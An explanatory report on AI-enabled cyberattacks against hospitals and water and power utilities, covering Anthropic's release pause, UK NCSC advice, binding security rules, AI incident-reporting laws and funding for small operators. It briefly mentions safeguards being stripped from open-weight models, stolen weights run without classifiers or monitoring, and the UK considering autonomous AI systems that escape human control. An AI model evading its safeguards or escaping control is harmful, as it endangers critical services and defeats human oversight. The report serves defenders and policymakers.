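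In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes that US law require risk assessments, independent testing and "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside a company with roughly the access of an employee. These evaluators could check whether a classifier works as well as the company says. Amodei also wants the government to be able to block a release that poses an unacceptable risk. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) supports these proposals, but his group, the AI Futures Project, thinks Amodei's plans fall far short of what is needed.

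### Anthropic's pause

In his essay of 30 November 2026, Amodei also announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, writes that the aim is for safety and security measures to keep up with development.

The company also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the main purposes were to protect model weights from theft and improve alignment, which means making models behave as their developers intend. Amodei said no security incident had caused the delay. He might extend it if he is not satisfied with progress by January, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay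 for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

The release pause affects attackers more directly, because it keeps Anthropic's next AI capabilities from the public until the company has better filters. It doesn't withdraw models that people already use. Amodei wrote that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another, so a competitor could soon release something similar. The pause would limit attacks much more if other leading companies joined it.

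The pretraining delay may do little to slow AI progress. Lifland's group estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though the group thought its model slightly underestimated the effect. For hospitals and utilities, the work on protecting the weights could matter more than the delay, because anyone who stole the weights could run the model without Anthropic's classifiers or account monitoring.

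### Attacks that developers can't stop

Amodei argues that whether a model can be misused for a cyberattack depends on its developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them. This is mostly true while the model stays on the developer's computers. But people can remove the safeguards from a model they can download, and these open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones.

Governments could restrict the release of powerful open-weight models, but defenders have good reasons to want them too. A hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patient data or network plans to another company, and the model's developer can't later withdraw it or raise the price. A US ban would not stop Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI from publishing their models. It could leave American defenders with fewer domestic models while attackers kept using the Chinese ones.

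A narrower rule could require companies that rent out servers or host open-weight models to check who their customers are and look for misuse. This would inconvenience attackers who rent their hardware. It would not affect a state that has its own servers, and a criminal could look for a host in a country without such a rule.

Many attacks do not need a frontier model. Better safeguards on new models would not have kept intruders out of the water utilities' exposed controllers in July or out of the firewalls with weak passwords.

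### What the British agency told organisations to do

The UK's NCSC responded to the Zero Energy results the day AISI published them. Its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* says progress in frontier AI changes the risk for all organisations. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that the agency considers any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier probably out of date.

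The agency said it was "possible – perhaps likely" that the newest models could break into some British company networks. It was most concerned about organisations that do not meet Cyber Essentials, a basic government-backed security standard, or the more demanding Cyber Assessment Framework. It cautioned that the results did not prove AI could reliably defeat any hardened organisation, and expected defenders to be able to detect such attacks.

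The agency told organisations to start with systems connected to the internet. They should disconnect any that don't need to be online, then monitor the rest and patch them "within hours (rather than days)". If an old system can't be scanned, patched or monitored, the owner should replace it or take it offline, and assume until then that an intruder may already be inside. It also recommended stronger logins, tested backups and practice in responding to incidents.

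Patching within hours would be a huge change for most organisations, which now tend to take months. The advice is more realistic because it puts disconnecting systems before patching them. A hospital with 40 systems on the internet might be unable to patch them all in a day, but if it disconnects 30, it may be able to patch the other ten. The short deadline also doesn't apply to a scanner or controller that outsiders can't reach.

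The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had been preparing organisations for more cyberattacks. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported in early November that the agency's head, Richard Horne, expected more incidents because attackers could now find and use long-tolerated weaknesses at a much larger scale. At that point, people were finding more flaws, but experts had not seen exploitation rise as well. In its announcement *Cyber chief*, the NCSC said it expected AI-powered attacks on the UK's critical infrastructure within two years and blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving organisations exposed.

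### Do hospitals and utilities have to protect themselves?

The NCSC's advice is not binding, and the rules that are binding vary greatly by country and industry.

| Rule | What it requires or would require | Status |
|---|---|---|
| North American grid security standards | Access controls, patch checks, incident plans and other measures, with stricter rules for more important sites | Mandatory |
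| Update to the US health data security rule | Multi-factor authentication, encryption, network segmentation and plans to restore critical systems within 72 hours | Proposed in January 2025 and not final at the end of that year |
| US cybersecurity checks for water utilities | State inspectors would have included cybersecurity in their regular inspections | Introduced in March 2023, withdrawn that October |
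| EU's NIS2 directive | Risk management, a first warning within 24 hours of a serious incident and a fuller report within 72 | In force since 2023, but 19 countries had not fully adopted it by May 2025 |
| UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Faster incident reports and new duties for important suppliers | Still a bill in October 2026 |

The North American grid has the strictest of these regimes in the US. Regulators can fine a company more than $1 million a day for each violation. A newer standard will require the more important sites to monitor traffic inside their networks, with the first deadlines in 2028. This monitoring could reveal an agent moving from machine to machine. The standards cover the high-voltage grid and larger generators, but not most of the local network that delivers electricity to homes.

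American hospitals already have to protect electronic patient data, but the existing rule lets them decide whether some measures are reasonable for them. The proposed update would remove much of that choice. One proposed requirement, multi-factor authentication, addresses a weakness that caused enormous damage at Change Healthcare. Another, a plan to restore systems within 72 hours, might be harder to carry out, as Monadnock's long outage suggests.

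The US health department estimated that the update would cost about $9 billion in the first year and $6 billion in each of the next four. Hospital groups asked the department to withdraw the proposal, arguing that hospitals could not afford it. The objection is serious because a rural hospital that spends its last reserves on compliance may have to cut care.

On the other hand, a hospital's weak security can also harm other hospitals, as the crowding at San Diego's other emergency departments showed. A hospital that considers only its own losses will therefore spend less on security than the region needs, which is an argument for governments to require better security and provide money for it.

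In 2023, the Environmental Protection Agency told states to check water utilities' cybersecurity during inspections. Three states sued, water associations joined them, and the agency withdrew the requirement after a court put it on hold. Utilities that serve more than 3,300 people still have to assess their risks and prepare an emergency plan, but the law doesn't require them to fix the problems they find. Since the summer's attacks, some experts have called for mandatory federal rules for operational technology.

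The British bill would let regulators bring critical suppliers under the rules, and these could include a laboratory such as Synnovis. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) says the government is considering additions to protect hospitals and utilities from AI-related risks, including autonomous systems that escape human control. The government is also working on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, which could spread faster and further than the emergencies governments usually plan for.

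These rules tend to exempt small operators. NIS2 leaves out most companies with fewer than 50 staff. Britain's existing rules generally cover only electricity generators with at least two gigawatts of capacity, far more than a small peaker plant has. The exemptions make sense if the aim is to protect the national grid, since losing one small plant hardly matters, but the case for them is weaker when an attacker can use agents to reach many small operators at once.

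### What do AI developers have to report?

Two American states have passed laws requiring AI developers to report serious incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives them 15 days to tell the state about a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours to alert an authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives them 72 hours. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that fines can reach $1 million for a first violation.

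California's legal definition of catastrophic risk would leave out most of the attacks that hospitals fear. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight and a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. If a criminal directed an agent to shut down one small hospital, the attack would probably not meet either condition. Anthropic chose to publish the GTG-1002 campaign, but the law probably would not have required it to report the campaign because GTG-1002's operators approved the main steps themselves.

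A wider duty to report misuse would help defenders, because developers can see AI use that victims can't. If developers had to share technical traces of serious campaigns with a government agency, the agency could warn other targets and better estimate how often attackers use AI. The British government is studying how organisations could report near misses, though the Cabinet Office has not settled the details.

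Courts could also hold developers responsible for some attacks. Amodei argues that companies should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, and that obeying an AI law should not protect them from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but both think that liability is not enough without regulation. Hospitals would find such lawsuits especially difficult because they seldom know which model the attacker used, or whether the attacker used one at all.

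### Who pays for small hospitals and utilities?

A mandate does little for an operator without the money or staff to meet it. CISA offers utilities free scans for exposed systems and known flaws, but somebody at the utility still has to act on the results. Since 2024, Microsoft has offered rural American hospitals discounts and free security assessments, and volunteers from the DEF CON hacker conference have helped small water utilities. Other efforts include a White House effort on Texas water systems, an infrastructure programme that Anthropic announced in October 2026, and a foundation involving Accenture, Dragos and SANS.

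Governments also use AI to defend their own systems. The UK Cabinet Office says two pilot projects have helped find and fix more than 1,000 possible flaws across government, and it plans to extend them. A village water utility, where one person may look after the pumps, the billing and the computers, could not easily do the same.

The most urgent repairs may not be expensive. CISA saw attackers target roughly 100 exposed water systems in July. At a hypothetical price of $5,000 each, putting 100 such systems behind secure connections would cost $500,000, which is less than the median ransom in Sophos' survey. Sites with very old equipment would cost more, but closing one exposed connection is a small job compared with rebuilding a whole network.

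Monitoring is harder to fund because it costs money every year. Keeping one person on watch at all times takes about five full-time staff, which no small utility can afford alone. If 50 utilities shared the team, each would pay for a tenth of a salary. A one-off grant can buy the monitoring equipment, but the utilities would still need yearly funding for the staff.
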